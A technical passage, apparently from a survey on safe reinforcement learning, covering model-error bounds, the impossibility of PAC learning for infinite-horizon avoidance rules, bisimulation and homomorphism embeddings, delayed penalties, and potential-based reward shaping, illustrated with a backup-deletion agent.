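Lobel and Parr (2024) set out the proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Discounted future reward is at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so putting a probability of ε on the wrong next states changes the value by at most γε ÷ (1 − γ). The same error can occur one step later, with its effect discounted by γ. The largest difference in value, Δ, therefore satisfies Δ ≤ γε ÷ (1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

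This overcounts, because it misplaces another ε at every step even when no correctly placed probability is left. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two models still share, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

difference ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε))

The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.001, as a share of the largest possible discounted reward.

| Discount factor | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
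|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.9999 | over 100% | 90.9% |

The bound in the last column is tight, because a two-state example attains it. In the environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it leaves that state with probability ε at each step and receives no reward afterwards. A designer who raises γ so that discounted reward ranks policies by their probability of success therefore needs a more accurate model as γ increases. A policy planned in the wrong model can fall short of the best policy by twice the bound, since the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

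### Errors before a deadline

A similar argument covers any event within n steps, such as losing the data within 1,000 steps. Imagine running one policy in the model and in the environment side by side, using the same random outcomes wherever the two agree. The runs separate with probability at most ε at each step, so they are still together after n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability of the event therefore differs by at most

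1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the probability of data loss in the model differs from the real probability by at most one percentage point. A designer who can accept data loss in at most 2% of real runs can then rely on any policy that loses data in at most 1% of runs in the model.

### A change too small to detect

As n grows, nε eventually exceeds 1 and the bound becomes uninformative. A better proof would not fix this, because *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* shows that avoidance without a deadline really is this sensitive to model errors. An example in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* shows why.

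Suppose an agent maintains a server indefinitely, running either script A or script B at every step. If both scripts are harmless, always running A is optimal and keeps the data safe forever. Now suppose A instead destroys the data with probability p > 0 each time it runs. Because p is the same at every step, always running A eventually destroys the data with probability 1, however small p is. Always running B is still safe. Changing one probability by p has therefore moved the policy "always run A" from the best possible value to the worst.

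An agent may be in either of two environments, one where only script A is harmful and one where only script B is. If it never stops, it must run at least one script infinitely often, so every sequence of choices is sure to fail in at least one of the environments. For any policy, the probabilities of staying safe forever in the two environments therefore add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin once to choose a script and then always running that script gives a probability of 1/2 in each environment, and no policy does better than 1/2 in both.

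Discounting hides this problem. The discounted rule scores a run that loses the data after k steps at 1 − γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 in a million, always running the harmful script scores about 0.9999. Either script is then nearly optimal in both environments, so a learner can easily meet the PAC standard. But this objective hardly distinguishes a policy that is certain to lose the data eventually from one that never loses it.

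### Why no PAC algorithm exists for avoidance

PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward. Using them for the avoidance problem would require a reduction to discounted reward that keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, because a learner gets only nearly optimal policies from samples. The earlier result of Alur and colleagues rules out such sampling-based reductions if they are *step-wise*, meaning that the modified simulator builds its steps from single steps of the original.

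The two scripts show why the reduction cannot work with a margin fixed in advance. When p is tiny, the two original environments are almost identical, and so are the modified ones. By the simulation lemma, some policy is then nearly optimal for discounted reward in both modified environments. A reduction with a fixed margin would turn this policy into one that is nearly optimal for avoidance in both originals, but no such policy exists.

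That leaves open whether some other algorithm could learn avoidance directly. Alur and colleagues prove that none can meet the PAC standard. A learner that runs the scripts N times sees no loss with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and its data then look the same in both environments. Whatever policy it outputs is within a margin below 1/2 of the best in at most one of them. In one of the environments, it therefore fails at least half the time when it has seen no loss. To keep its failure probability at or below δ, it needs

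½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, and so N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) derives this bound from a similar pair of environments. For δ = 5%, the learner needs 2.3 million samples if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Jothimurugan and colleagues stress that this holds even if N can be exponential in the permitted quantities, or any other function of them, so the problem is not one of efficiency.

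### Rules that a bounded prefix decides

Yang and colleagues found exactly which temporal rules this result does not cover. They prove that a rule in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is some fixed number of steps H after which every run has definitely kept or broken it. "Never lose the data in the first 1,000 steps" is learnable, but it stops being learnable if the step limit is removed. "Never delete before a check" isn't learnable either, because an agent that has neither deleted nor checked so far may still break the rule at any later step.

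For finitary rules, the learner can record progress in the state, give a reward of 1 at step H if the run has kept the rule, and use a known PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps. For every other rule, Yang and colleagues find a pattern of labels that keeps the rule (or breaks it) if it repeats forever. However many times it has repeated, a different ending reverses the verdict. They then build two environments in which the agent repeats this pattern until a rare transition takes it to one ending or the other. The actions that lead to the two endings are swapped between the environments, so the learner faces the same problem as with the scripts.

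The theorem is about learning a rule in every possible environment. In the backup example, every run ends after at most three actions, so a designer who knows this can treat any rule as finitary.

Yang and colleagues also tested published learning algorithms on the objective "eventually reach the goal", lowering the probability of the decisive transition from 0.1 to 0.001. For each value, they measured how many samples an algorithm needed to have at least a 90% chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number rose steeply as the transition became rarer, so someone who doesn't know how rare it is cannot tell whether an algorithm has had enough samples.

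Switching from logic to rewards does not by itself avoid the problem. A reward of 1 for every safe step, averaged over an infinite run, is just as sensitive to p. An objective is learnable here if the distant future counts for little or nothing.

### What the learner could know in advance

The most common way to recover a guarantee is to assume a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If the designer of the maintenance agent knows that no such probability is below 0.001, then after 2,995 harmless runs of a script, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that it will never cause harm. Without the assumption, the designer could conclude only that the script rarely causes harm, if ever. The assumption is reasonable for a board game with known dice, but nobody is likely to know that every possible fault in a file server has a probability of at least one in a thousand.

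*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a less direct quantity, the *recurrence time* T. Within T steps, a run must with high probability have entered a part of the environment that it never leaves and visited every state there twice. Its behaviour by then shows what it will keep doing forever. The algorithm treats every action it has not tried often enough as certain to succeed, so its policies keep exploring those actions. It stops once the current policy can take only well-sampled actions within T steps.

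The number of samples is polynomial in T but can still be very large. In a small grid world with 12 states, four actions and T = 19, the paper's formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state to find a policy within 0.3 of the best with 90% confidence. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned in the experiments was optimal, so the required number is probably far higher than necessary. If the designer knew only the smallest transition probability, about 0.2 in this grid, the paper's formula for T would give up to 22 billion steps instead of 19.

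Another option, used in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), is to assume a bound L on the expected number of steps to the target among the runs that reach it. Only a small share of those runs can take many times longer than L steps. Ignoring everything after 2(L + 1) ÷ m steps therefore changes the probability of reaching the target by at most m/2, and it leaves a learnable problem with a deadline. For L = 20 and m = 0.02, the deadline is 2,100 steps.

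The probabilistic shields described earlier need the true probabilities, but shields can also work from estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a set of plausible values learned from samples and requires safety under the worst of them. In the paper's experiments, the shields kept agents safe in unknown environments, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. How strict such a shield must be depends on the horizon. After 10,000 harmless runs of a script, the 95% upper limit on its hazard is about 0.03% per run. Unless the designer has some other reason to rule the loss out, the worst case is a 3% chance of loss over 100 runs, 26% over 1,000, and 100% over an unlimited number.

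### Checking a policy from samples

A designer who already has a policy may only want to test it. If there is a deadline, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate the policy's probability of loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the environment is.

Without a deadline, testing runs into the same difficulty as learning. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) consider the claim that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1, for example that an agent always shuts down safely in the end. Suppose the agent sometimes enters a state that it leaves with probability one in a billion per step. In any sample of realistic size, that state looks the same as one the agent never leaves. They prove that no algorithm can produce or check a proof of the claim with a number of samples that depends only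 on the size of the problem and the required confidence.

If the smallest nonzero probability is known, they can certify the claim by estimating a model and computing the expected number of steps to the target from each state. In the model, this number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If it still falls on average in the true environment, the agent is certain to arrive. But the number of samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the distance to the target. In tests on seven small environments, the certificate from a slightly wrong model was always valid, including in three where the theorem could not guarantee this.

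### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (ICML 2026) presents an algorithm that does not require the smallest nonzero transition probability as an input, because it guesses a lower bound. In stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least pₖ and samples each action enough times that any transition with at least that probability would almost surely have appeared. The probability of missing such a transition in y samples is at most (1 − pₖ)ʸ. For 99.9% confidence of seeing it, a guess of 0.1 requires 66 samples, 0.01 requires 688, and 0.001 requires 6,905.

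The algorithm then treats unseen transitions as impossible and puts confidence limits on the others. It finds the end components, where the agent could stay forever, and computes lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the target. An unseen transition can make these bounds wrong because it might lead out of what looks like an end component. If the guess was low enough, the stage's policy has an ordinary PAC guarantee. The next stage uses a smaller guess and stricter requirements.

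The theorem is that, with probability 1, every policy the algorithm outputs after some stage is optimal. Three facts lead to this:

- The guesses shrink towards zero, so they eventually fall below the true smallest probability and stay there.
- If the allowed failure probabilities shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, only finitely many stages fail.
- When the agent sees the state, only finitely many policies without memory need comparing. Once the margin is smaller than the gap between the best value and the next best, a nearly optimal policy has to be optimal.

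This does not contradict the impossibility results, because nobody can tell when the last bad stage is over. With the two scripts, the algorithm may recommend the harmful script at every stage until its guess falls to about p, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) ran this algorithm on nine standard verification benchmarks, allowing 36 hours for each run. The error fell below 0.01 and stayed there on only two. One of these has just seven states, yet the algorithm needed 28 million samples. On the other seven benchmarks, the final error was between 0.02 and 0.12.

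The Quasar algorithm keeps one estimate for each state and action, without building a model. It is ordinary Q-learning without a discount factor, and its estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent can't postpone the end of a run forever. The longest expected time to the end, Tₘₐₓ, then limits how slowly the error shrinks, as the discount factor normally would. A full update reduces the error, suitably weighted, to at most 1 − 1/Tₘₐₓ times its previous size. The algorithm can run without Tₘₐₓ being known, but working out how many samples are enough requires it.

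Quasar's best version got its error below 0.01 on all nine benchmarks, usually with far fewer samples, but the comparison favors it. On six benchmarks the true answer is 1, and Quasar's first update copies the value of the next state, so a single successful run can set the estimate to exactly 1. On a seventh, the true probability is about 1 in 50,000, and Quasar's final error is the same size, which is the error an estimate of zero would give. An error limit of 0.01 therefore can't show whether an algorithm can estimate the probability of rare harms. The remaining two benchmarks, with true answers of 0.551 and 0.5, took about 10,000 and 10 million samples respectively.

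### Learning when the state is hidden

All of these learning algorithms assume that the learner sees the state. The impossibility results also hold for POMDPs, because an environment with visible states is a special case of a POMDP, but this does not imply that the positive results do.

The bound of nε still holds if ε also covers errors in the observation probabilities, because it applies to a single policy evaluated in two models, and that policy can be any function of the history. Getting an accurate model is harder, and learning can take exponentially many samples even with a deadline. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a combination lock with a good and a bad hidden state at each step. Only one sequence of actions keeps the agent in the good state, and the observations reveal nothing until the end. With 10 actions and 19 choices to make,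 there are 10¹⁹ sequences, and the learner can do little better than try them one by one.

*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) studies conditions that avoid this cost. Roughly, different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different observations, over one step or several. (This is not the same as the "revealing" condition in the previous section, under which the agent sometimes learns the exact state.)

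If the agent never sees the outcome, even unlimited samples may not be enough to learn how risky a plan is. Suppose the learner in the backup example knows neither how many backups are corrupt nor how reliable the check is, and deletion produces no informative observation. It can check as many backups as it likes, twice each. Both readings will be good in 58% of cases, both will be bad in 10%, and they will disagree in 32%. The original numbers produce these frequencies, but they would be the same if half of all backups were corrupt and the check returned "good" for 92% of intact backups and 56% of corrupt ones. In that case, the one-check plan would lose data in 28% of runs instead of 2%, and the two-check plan in about 16% instead of 0.4%. Opening and inspecting 20 backups would usually distinguish the two cases, since about two would be corrupt in the first and about ten in the second.

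## When does an objective carry over exactly to a larger environment?

A designer who has shown that an agent loses data in at most 2% of runs will usually deploy it in an environment larger than the model. A real file server has other users, a clock and a varying load, which the backup model leaves out. Repeating the analysis with every detail may take too long, because each addition multiplies the number of states. Some additions provably leave the earlier results unchanged, but others invalidate them even though the data, the backup and the check all behave as before.

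### A map that ignores the additions

An *embedding* places the original model inside a larger one, with a map f from each larger state to an original state. For example, f sends both "backup intact, server busy" and "backup intact, server quiet" to "backup intact". Write T̂ and R̂ for the larger environment's transition and reward functions, and suppose for simplicity that each original state has exactly one observation. The following conditions must hold for every larger state x and every original action a:

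- The state x has the same labels as f(x), at least for the labels that the objective uses.
- The rewards match: R̂(x, a) = R(f(x), a).
- In x, the agent receives the observation that belongs to f(x), possibly with something extra.
- For every original state s′, the probabilities of moving to the larger states that map to s′ add up to the original probability:

Σ T̂(x′ | x, a) = T(s′ | f(x), a), where the sum covers all x′ with f(x′) = s′

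The starting probabilities must add up in the same way. For example, the product of an environment and an automaton is an embedding, with a map that sends each pair (s, q) to s.

The condition on transitions has to hold in each larger state, not just on average across them. Suppose a check is right with probability 0.9 on a quiet server and 0.7 on a busy one, and half of all runs use a busy server. The average is still 0.8, and the one-check plan still loses data in 2% of runs. But a corrupt backup now passes two checks with probability ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.05 instead of 0.04, because errors tend to occur together on busy servers. The two-check plan therefore loses data in 0.5% of runs instead of 0.4%.

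### Why a fixed policy keeps its value

Many paths in the larger environment can map to the same original path. Let w = s₀a₀s₁…sₙ be an original path, let P(w) be its probability in the original model, and let P̂(w) be the total probability of all paths in the larger environment that map to it. If the policy π uses only the original observations and its own past actions, then P̂(w) = P(w) for every w.

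The proof is by induction on the length of the path. A path with no steps consists only of a starting state, and the starting probabilities match by assumption. Now suppose the claim holds for w. All the larger paths that map to w produce the same history h, so the policy takes action a after each of them with the same probability, π(a | h). Whichever larger state the path has reached, the next state maps to s′ with probability T(s′ | sₙ, a). Therefore

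P̂(w a s′) = P̂(w) · π(a | h) · T(s′ | sₙ, a) = P(w) · π(a | h) · T(s′ | sₙ, a) = P(w a s′)

and the claim also holds for paths that are one step longer.

The probabilities of finite paths determine those of infinite runs. Whether a run reaches a labelled state and how much reward it collects depend only on the original path. The policy therefore has the same probability of reaching bad states and the same distribution of reward in both environments. Expected reward and measures of the distribution's bad tail, such as conditional value-at-risk, also carry over.

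### Bisimulation and homomorphism

States within a single model can be matched in the same way. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, define a *bisimulation* as a division of the states into groups such that, under every action, any two states in the same group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. For a reachability objective, states in the same group must also have the same labels. Robin Milner and David Park introduced the idea around 1980 for systems without probabilities, and other researchers later added probabilities and rewards.

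In an embedding, the states of the larger environment that map to the same original state form the groups of a bisimulation. Conversely, a designer who finds a bisimulation can build a smaller model with one state per group, and the map from each state to its group is an embedding. If the agent cannot see the state, all states in a group must also produce the same original observation.

Merging two states can change the objective even when the agent cannot tell them apart. Castro and Panangaden, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with *trace equivalence*, which requires only that two states produce the same probabilities of observation sequences for every sequence of actions. They show that the relationship between the two depends on how much the agent can observe. In the backup example, if no checks are left and deletion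 produces no informative observation, "backup intact" and "backup corrupt" are trace equivalent. But deletion loses the data only if the backup is corrupt, so merging the two states would remove the distinction that the safety objective depends on.

A *homomorphism* matches actions as well as states. Suppose button 1 deletes the data and button 2 stops the run on some servers, while on others they are swapped. Bisimulation compares button 1 with button 1, so it treats the two kinds of server as different. A homomorphism has a second map, gₓ, which translates each action in the larger state x into an original action. The reward and transition conditions then compare action a in x with action gₓ(a) in f(x). If gₓ leaves every action unchanged, the homomorphism is a bisimulation (*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, 2026).

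To use an original policy in the larger environment, the agent *lifts* it. In state x, the agent looks up the action that the policy chooses in f(x) and takes an action that gₓ translates into it. If several actions qualify, the usual definition divides the probability equally between them, though any division works. Panangaden and colleagues state two theorems for agents that see the state. Every lifted policy keeps its value, and an optimal policy stays optimal after lifting. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) also stresses the result about optimal policies, which allows a planner to work in the smaller model alone. Panangaden and colleagues' own contribution is to extend both theorems to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and motor forces of a robot. Their proofs use induction on the number of steps for which the agent collects rewards.

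When the state is hidden, lifting also requires that the translation of actions depend only on what the agent has observed. If different kinds of server use different buttons to delete, an agent that doesn't know which kind it is on can't carry out the instruction "delete".

Some purposes don't require matching every step exactly. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a weaker condition for a good abstraction and proves that every homomorphism and every bisimulation meets it. The paper also gives a model that meets this condition even though no homomorphism exists.

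### Finding the groups by splitting

If the designer has the larger model but no map, an algorithm can find one. *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) describes the procedure for a fixed policy, under which the environment becomes a Markov chain with a cost for each state:

1. Put states in the same group if they have the same cost.
2. Pick a group C, and split every group according to its states' probability of moving into C in one step.
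3. Repeat with other groups until all the states in each group have the same probability of moving into every group.

When the agent still has a choice of actions, the algorithm compares the probabilities separately for each action. For a reachability objective with hidden states, the starting groups must also separate states with different labels or observations.

If the server in the backup problem can be quiet or busy, the model has seven states, ignoring rewards and readings: two with an intact backup, two with a corrupt one, "finished", "data lost" and "stopped". Only "finished" and "data lost" have labels, so the other five states start in one group. Under deletion, the two corrupt states move to "data lost" with probability 1 and the other three with probability 0, so the algorithm separates the corrupt states from the other three. It then separates the two intact states from "stopped"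 because their probabilities of moving to "finished" differ. The load may change at random during the run, but each change leads to another state in the same group, so no further splits occur. The five resulting groups are the five states of the original model.

Suppose a busy server ignores the delete command once in a thousand times. The two intact states then move to "finished" with probabilities 1 and 0.999, and the algorithm separates them. Panangaden and colleagues warn that bisimulation is not robust to small changes like this one. If the designer has estimated the probabilities from data, the estimates for two states will almost never match exactly, even if the states are truly identical.

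The algorithm is fast; *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives a running time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. But the algorithm takes the complete larger model as input, so someone who can't write that model down can't use it.

### Three meanings of "carries over"

A designer who says that a result carries over to a larger environment could mean any of these claims:

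- A particular policy keeps its value.
- The policy that was best in the original is still the best.
- No policy is more dangerous than the original analysis allows.

The induction proves only that a policy using just the original observations keeps its value in the larger environment. The other two claims cover every policy available there, including those that use the extra observations.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem cannot listen, so it has no evidence about which of the two doors is dangerous. It may open one door or neither. If it opens the left door with probability p and the right door with probability q, it meets the danger with probability ½p + ½q, which is at most 0.5 because p + q ≤ 1. A verifier can therefore prove that no policy has more than a 0.5 probability of meeting the danger.

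The larger environment adds a sign that shows which door is dangerous. The map f discards the sign, and every condition of the embedding holds. An agent that doesn't use the sign meets the danger with the same probability as before. But an agent that always opens the door shown on the sign meets the danger with probability 1, so the limit of 0.5 no longer holds for every policy. The best policy also changes. An agent trying to go through the safe door succeeds at most half the time without the sign, but can always succeed with it.

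The limit held in the original environment only because no agent there knew enough to find the danger reliably. It is therefore unreliable if nobody knows which policy the agent will follow, for example because the agent is still learning.

Some extra observations change neither the best achievable value nor the worst. A clock is one example, provided the time carries no information about the hidden states beyond what the original history already gives. For any policy that uses the clock, there is another that ignores it but takes each action, after each original history, as often as the first does on average. Both policies produce the same probabilities of original paths, and so the same value. No such policy exists for the sign, because an agent that opens the door named on the sign opens the left one more often when the danger is on the left, and no policy that uses only the original observations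 can do that.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) has to match policies in both directions for a similar reason. It proves that the agent can guarantee the same probability of winning in two games against an opponent. To do this, it translates both players' policies from each game to the other and shows that matching pairs of policies give the same probability of winning.

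*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives a condition on the smaller model that preserves the optimal values but not the value of every policy. To preserve a policy's value exactly, it also requires the policy to act the same way in all situations that the map merges. An agent that deletes at night and stops during the day breaks this requirement if the map merges night and day. Its expected reward from "backup intact" depends on the time, so no single value in the smaller model can be correct for both.

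If a verifier calculates a limit on harm for an agent that sees the whole original state, that limit still holds when the agent receives extra observations, because they cannot tell the agent anything more about that state. In the backup example, the 10% limit therefore holds in every embedding that adds no new actions. In the two-door example, the limit is 1, which is correct but useless if the agent will never see a sign.

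Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, study how loose such limits can be in distributed systems, whose components share little information. For example, one component may toss a coin and another guess the result. A standard model checker considers policies that see the whole state, so it calculates that the guesser can always be right, when it can be right only half the time. Allowing only policies that the components could carry out with their own information removes the overestimate, but Giro and D'Argenio show that the maximum and minimum probabilities are then neither decidable nor approximable in general.

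### New actions

The conditions of an embedding compare the two environments only under the original actions. Suppose the server also has a command that destroys the data and the backup together. The four plans in the backup example never use it, so their values don't change. But the highest probability of data loss over all policies rises from 10% to 100%.

A new action, such as an error-free check, can also make a better plan possible than the old best one. A claim about the best policy, or about every policy, therefore needs a new analysis whenever somebody adds an action, unless a homomorphism maps that action to an old one. For example, a homomorphism can map a second name for the delete command to the original command.

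Another option is to remove the unsafe actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by wrapping the original environment. Every safe policy has the same transition probabilities and expected rewards in both environments, and every policy for the wrapped environment corresponds to a policy for the original with the same probabilities and rewards. The best policy in the wrapped environment is therefore the best safe policy in the original.

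When the agent attempts an unsafe action, the wrapper has to substitute a safe one. If it always substitutes the same safe action, the agent cannot distinguish the two and has no reason to avoid the unsafe one, unless the designer also changes the reward. The violations that occurred after Carr and colleagues suddenly removed their shields suggest that removing the wrapper later would then be dangerous.

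### Waiting steps and a late penalty

The same action often takes more steps in a larger environment, since a command may wait in a queue or a result may arrive after a network delay. During such a *waiting step*, the larger state changes but its image under f stays the same, so the transition probabilities no longer match the original model's step by step. However, removing these repeated states from the mapped path leaves the original path.

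Reachability depends only on which states a run visits, so adding waiting steps doesn't affect it as long as every wait eventually ends. Undiscounted total reward is also unchanged if the waiting steps have a reward of 0. Waiting steps can change whether a run satisfies a rule with a deadline, because harm that used to occur within 1,000 steps may now occur later. The same delay can change whether a run satisfies a temporal rule that uses X ("in the next step").

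The policy must also ignore the waiting steps. Suppose the two-check controller asks for a second check, the server is busy, and the screen still shows the first good reading. A controller that counts this as a second good reading will delete after one real check and lose data in 2% of runs instead of 0.4%. If corrupt backups take longer to check, the length of the wait is also an extra observation from which the agent can learn about the backup.

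The discounted reward changes even if the policy handles the waits correctly. Suppose that in the backup example, the penalty for data loss is L = 200 and the discount factor is γ = 0.95. The reward for finishing still arrives immediately, but data behind a corrupt backup disappear only 50 steps after the deletion, when the server empties its trash. The agent cannot undo the deletion in the meantime. At the time of deletion, the penalty is then worth 200 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 15.

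| Plan | Expected discounted reward, immediate penalty | Expected discounted reward, penalty 50 steps later | Loses data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −11.00 | 7.46 | 10% |
| Delete after one good reading | 2.04 | 5.55 | 2% |
| Delete after two good readings | 2.77 | 3.44 | 0.4% |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan with the highest discounted reward changes from checking twice to not checking at all, and switching to it raises the probability of data loss from 0.4% to 10%. Each plan still loses data exactly as often as before, so a designer who measured only the probability of loss under a fixed plan would see no difference.

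Even a delay of six steps makes one check better than two, and with a delay of 32 steps or more, deleting at once is best. If the reward for finishing is also 50 steps late, the agent does nothing, because the checks still carry an immediate penalty and the reward for finishing is worth less than 1. A delay can therefore make an agent reckless or idle, depending on which rewards it affects.

A designer who knows the length of the delay can raise the penalty to about 2,600, so that its discounted value at the time of deletion is again 200. A more general repair is to set the discount factor to 1 on waiting steps, using the transition-dependent discounts that Bowling and colleagues allow, but the training software must then be able to recognise a waiting step. The problem also disappears if there is no discounting at all.

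### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Larger environments may also come with extra rewards. Designers often add them deliberately, to guide a learner that would otherwise receive a reward only at the end of a run. These additions break the condition that rewards must match, but one kind of added reward still leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the reward

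F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the potential that one transition adds is the one that the next subtracts, so nearly everything cancels. After n steps, the total discounted shaping reward is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the value of every policy from a given starting state, so the ranking of the policies does not change. An agent also can't gain by going round in circles. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this prevents a failure that Randløv and Alstrøm observed in 1998. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the best policy worse in some environment.

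When a run ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and its size depends on the final state and the length of the run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent will prefer the worthless goal because of its higher potential. Setting the potential of every end state to 0 prevents this.

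In the backup example, suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives a potential of 100 to both "finished" and "data lost", because the original data are gone in both, and 0 to every other state. With L = 200 and no discounting, the best plan before shaping is to check twice, which has an expected reward of 3.22. Shaping adds 100 to every run in which the agent deletes. This raises the expected reward of deleting at once from −11 to 89, but raises that of checking twice only to 61.2. The agent therefore deletes without checking and loses data in 10% of runs. If the potential were 0 in all end states, checking twice would still be the best plan.

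Some designers choose to break the end-state condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is for reaching a goal. If every end state has a potential of 0, all runs that miss the goal have the same total reward, so the totals do not show which run came closest. To speed up learning, the paper's method keeps nonzero potentials at the end of a run, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. This tradeoff is reasonable in a maze but poor when the end states include "data lost".

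Adding the same constant to every policy's value doesn't change their ranking, but it can change which policies meet a threshold. If the designer shapes the cost in a constrained POMDP, every policy's expected cost changes by −Φ(s₀), so the cost limit has to change by the same amount.

When the agent can't see the state, the potential can depend on its belief or its history, because the shaping terms cancel in the same way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko with extending shaping to POMDPs in 2016. The terms also cancel when the potential depends on the hidden state, but shaping rewards that the agent sees can reveal information about that state and so change the best policy.

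Bahrpeyma also discusses potentials that change during training. The guarantee still holds if each transition subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves, as it stood on leaving, and adds the potential of the next state, as it stood on arrival. If a learner stores old transitions and later updates only one of the two terms, the potentials no longer cancel.

### Separate models for reward and safety

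Reachability and cumulative reward objectives both need matching transitions. Reachability also needs matching labels, and cumulative reward needs matching rewards instead of labels. A designer can therefore use one small model for safety and a different one for reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) gives an example for safety objectives, in which an agent shares an arena with adversaries it cannot control. The agent may receive a reward only the first time it takes a particular edge, so a model of its performance has to record which edges it has used. Collisions don't depend on this record, so the safety model can omit it and can be exponentially smaller as a result.

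Suppose there is one adversary, the arena has ten positions, and 20 edges each give a reward on first use. The full game then needs a state for each combination of the two positions and the record of used edges:

| Model | State contains | Number of states | Preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | both positions, used edges | 10 × 10 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 million | reward and collisions |
| Safety model | both positions | 10 × 10 = 100 | collisions |
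| Reward model | agent's position, used edges | 10 × 2²⁰ ≈ 10.5 million | reward |

The map to the safety model ignores the used edges. It preserves the label "collision", and it preserves the transition probabilities if neither player's possible moves depend on the used edges. If the adversary were more likely to guard unused edges, two full states with the same positions would have different transition probabilities, and the safety model would be wrong. The map to the reward model ignores the adversary, so it is valid only if the adversary can neither block the agent nor end the run by catching it.

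Even if both maps are valid, solving the two models separately does not solve the original problem. Suppose the agent must choose between two corridors, one worth 10 and the other worth 6. The adversary stands in one of them at random, and the agent can see which. The best expected reward in the reward model is 10, but an agent that follows the policy earning it collides in half of its runs. The lowest probability of a collision in the safety model is 0, but an agent that never collides earns 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. Neither small model contains enough information to calculate that average.

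One solution is to use the safety model to protect an agent that learns in the full game. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) starts from an abstraction that keeps only what matters for the safety cost and preserves the expected cost of each of its policies exactly. A policy for this abstraction is safe in the real environment but may earn less than it could. In the arena, an agent following it would see both positions but not the used edges, so it might return for rewards it had already collected. A policy for the full state can earn the most but has no safety guarantee while the agent is still learning. Simão and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their algorithm can switch from the cautious policy to the more rewarding one during training without breaking the safety constraint.

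The safety model is harder to build when each agent sees only part of the state. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) projects a system with several agents onto what one of them can observe. Suppose two robots can each be outside a narrow doorway (0) or in it (1), and the only unsafe state is (1, 1), with both in it. One way to project the safe states keeps every position of the first robot that is safe for at least one position of the other. This keeps both 0 and 1, so it permits a collision. The paper's *restricted* projection keeps a position only if it is safe wherever the other robot is, which leaves only 0. If both robots follow this rule, they never collide, but neither ever goes through the doorway.

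## What can be guaranteed when the larger environment is only partly known?

The designer has to know the transition probabilities of the larger environment to prove that a result carries over exactly. For a real file server, the designer is more likely to know only which transitions are possible, a range for each probability, or a short list of candidate environments. This can be enough to prove an upper limit on the probability of data loss, but not to calculate it exactly.

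### One-way imitation

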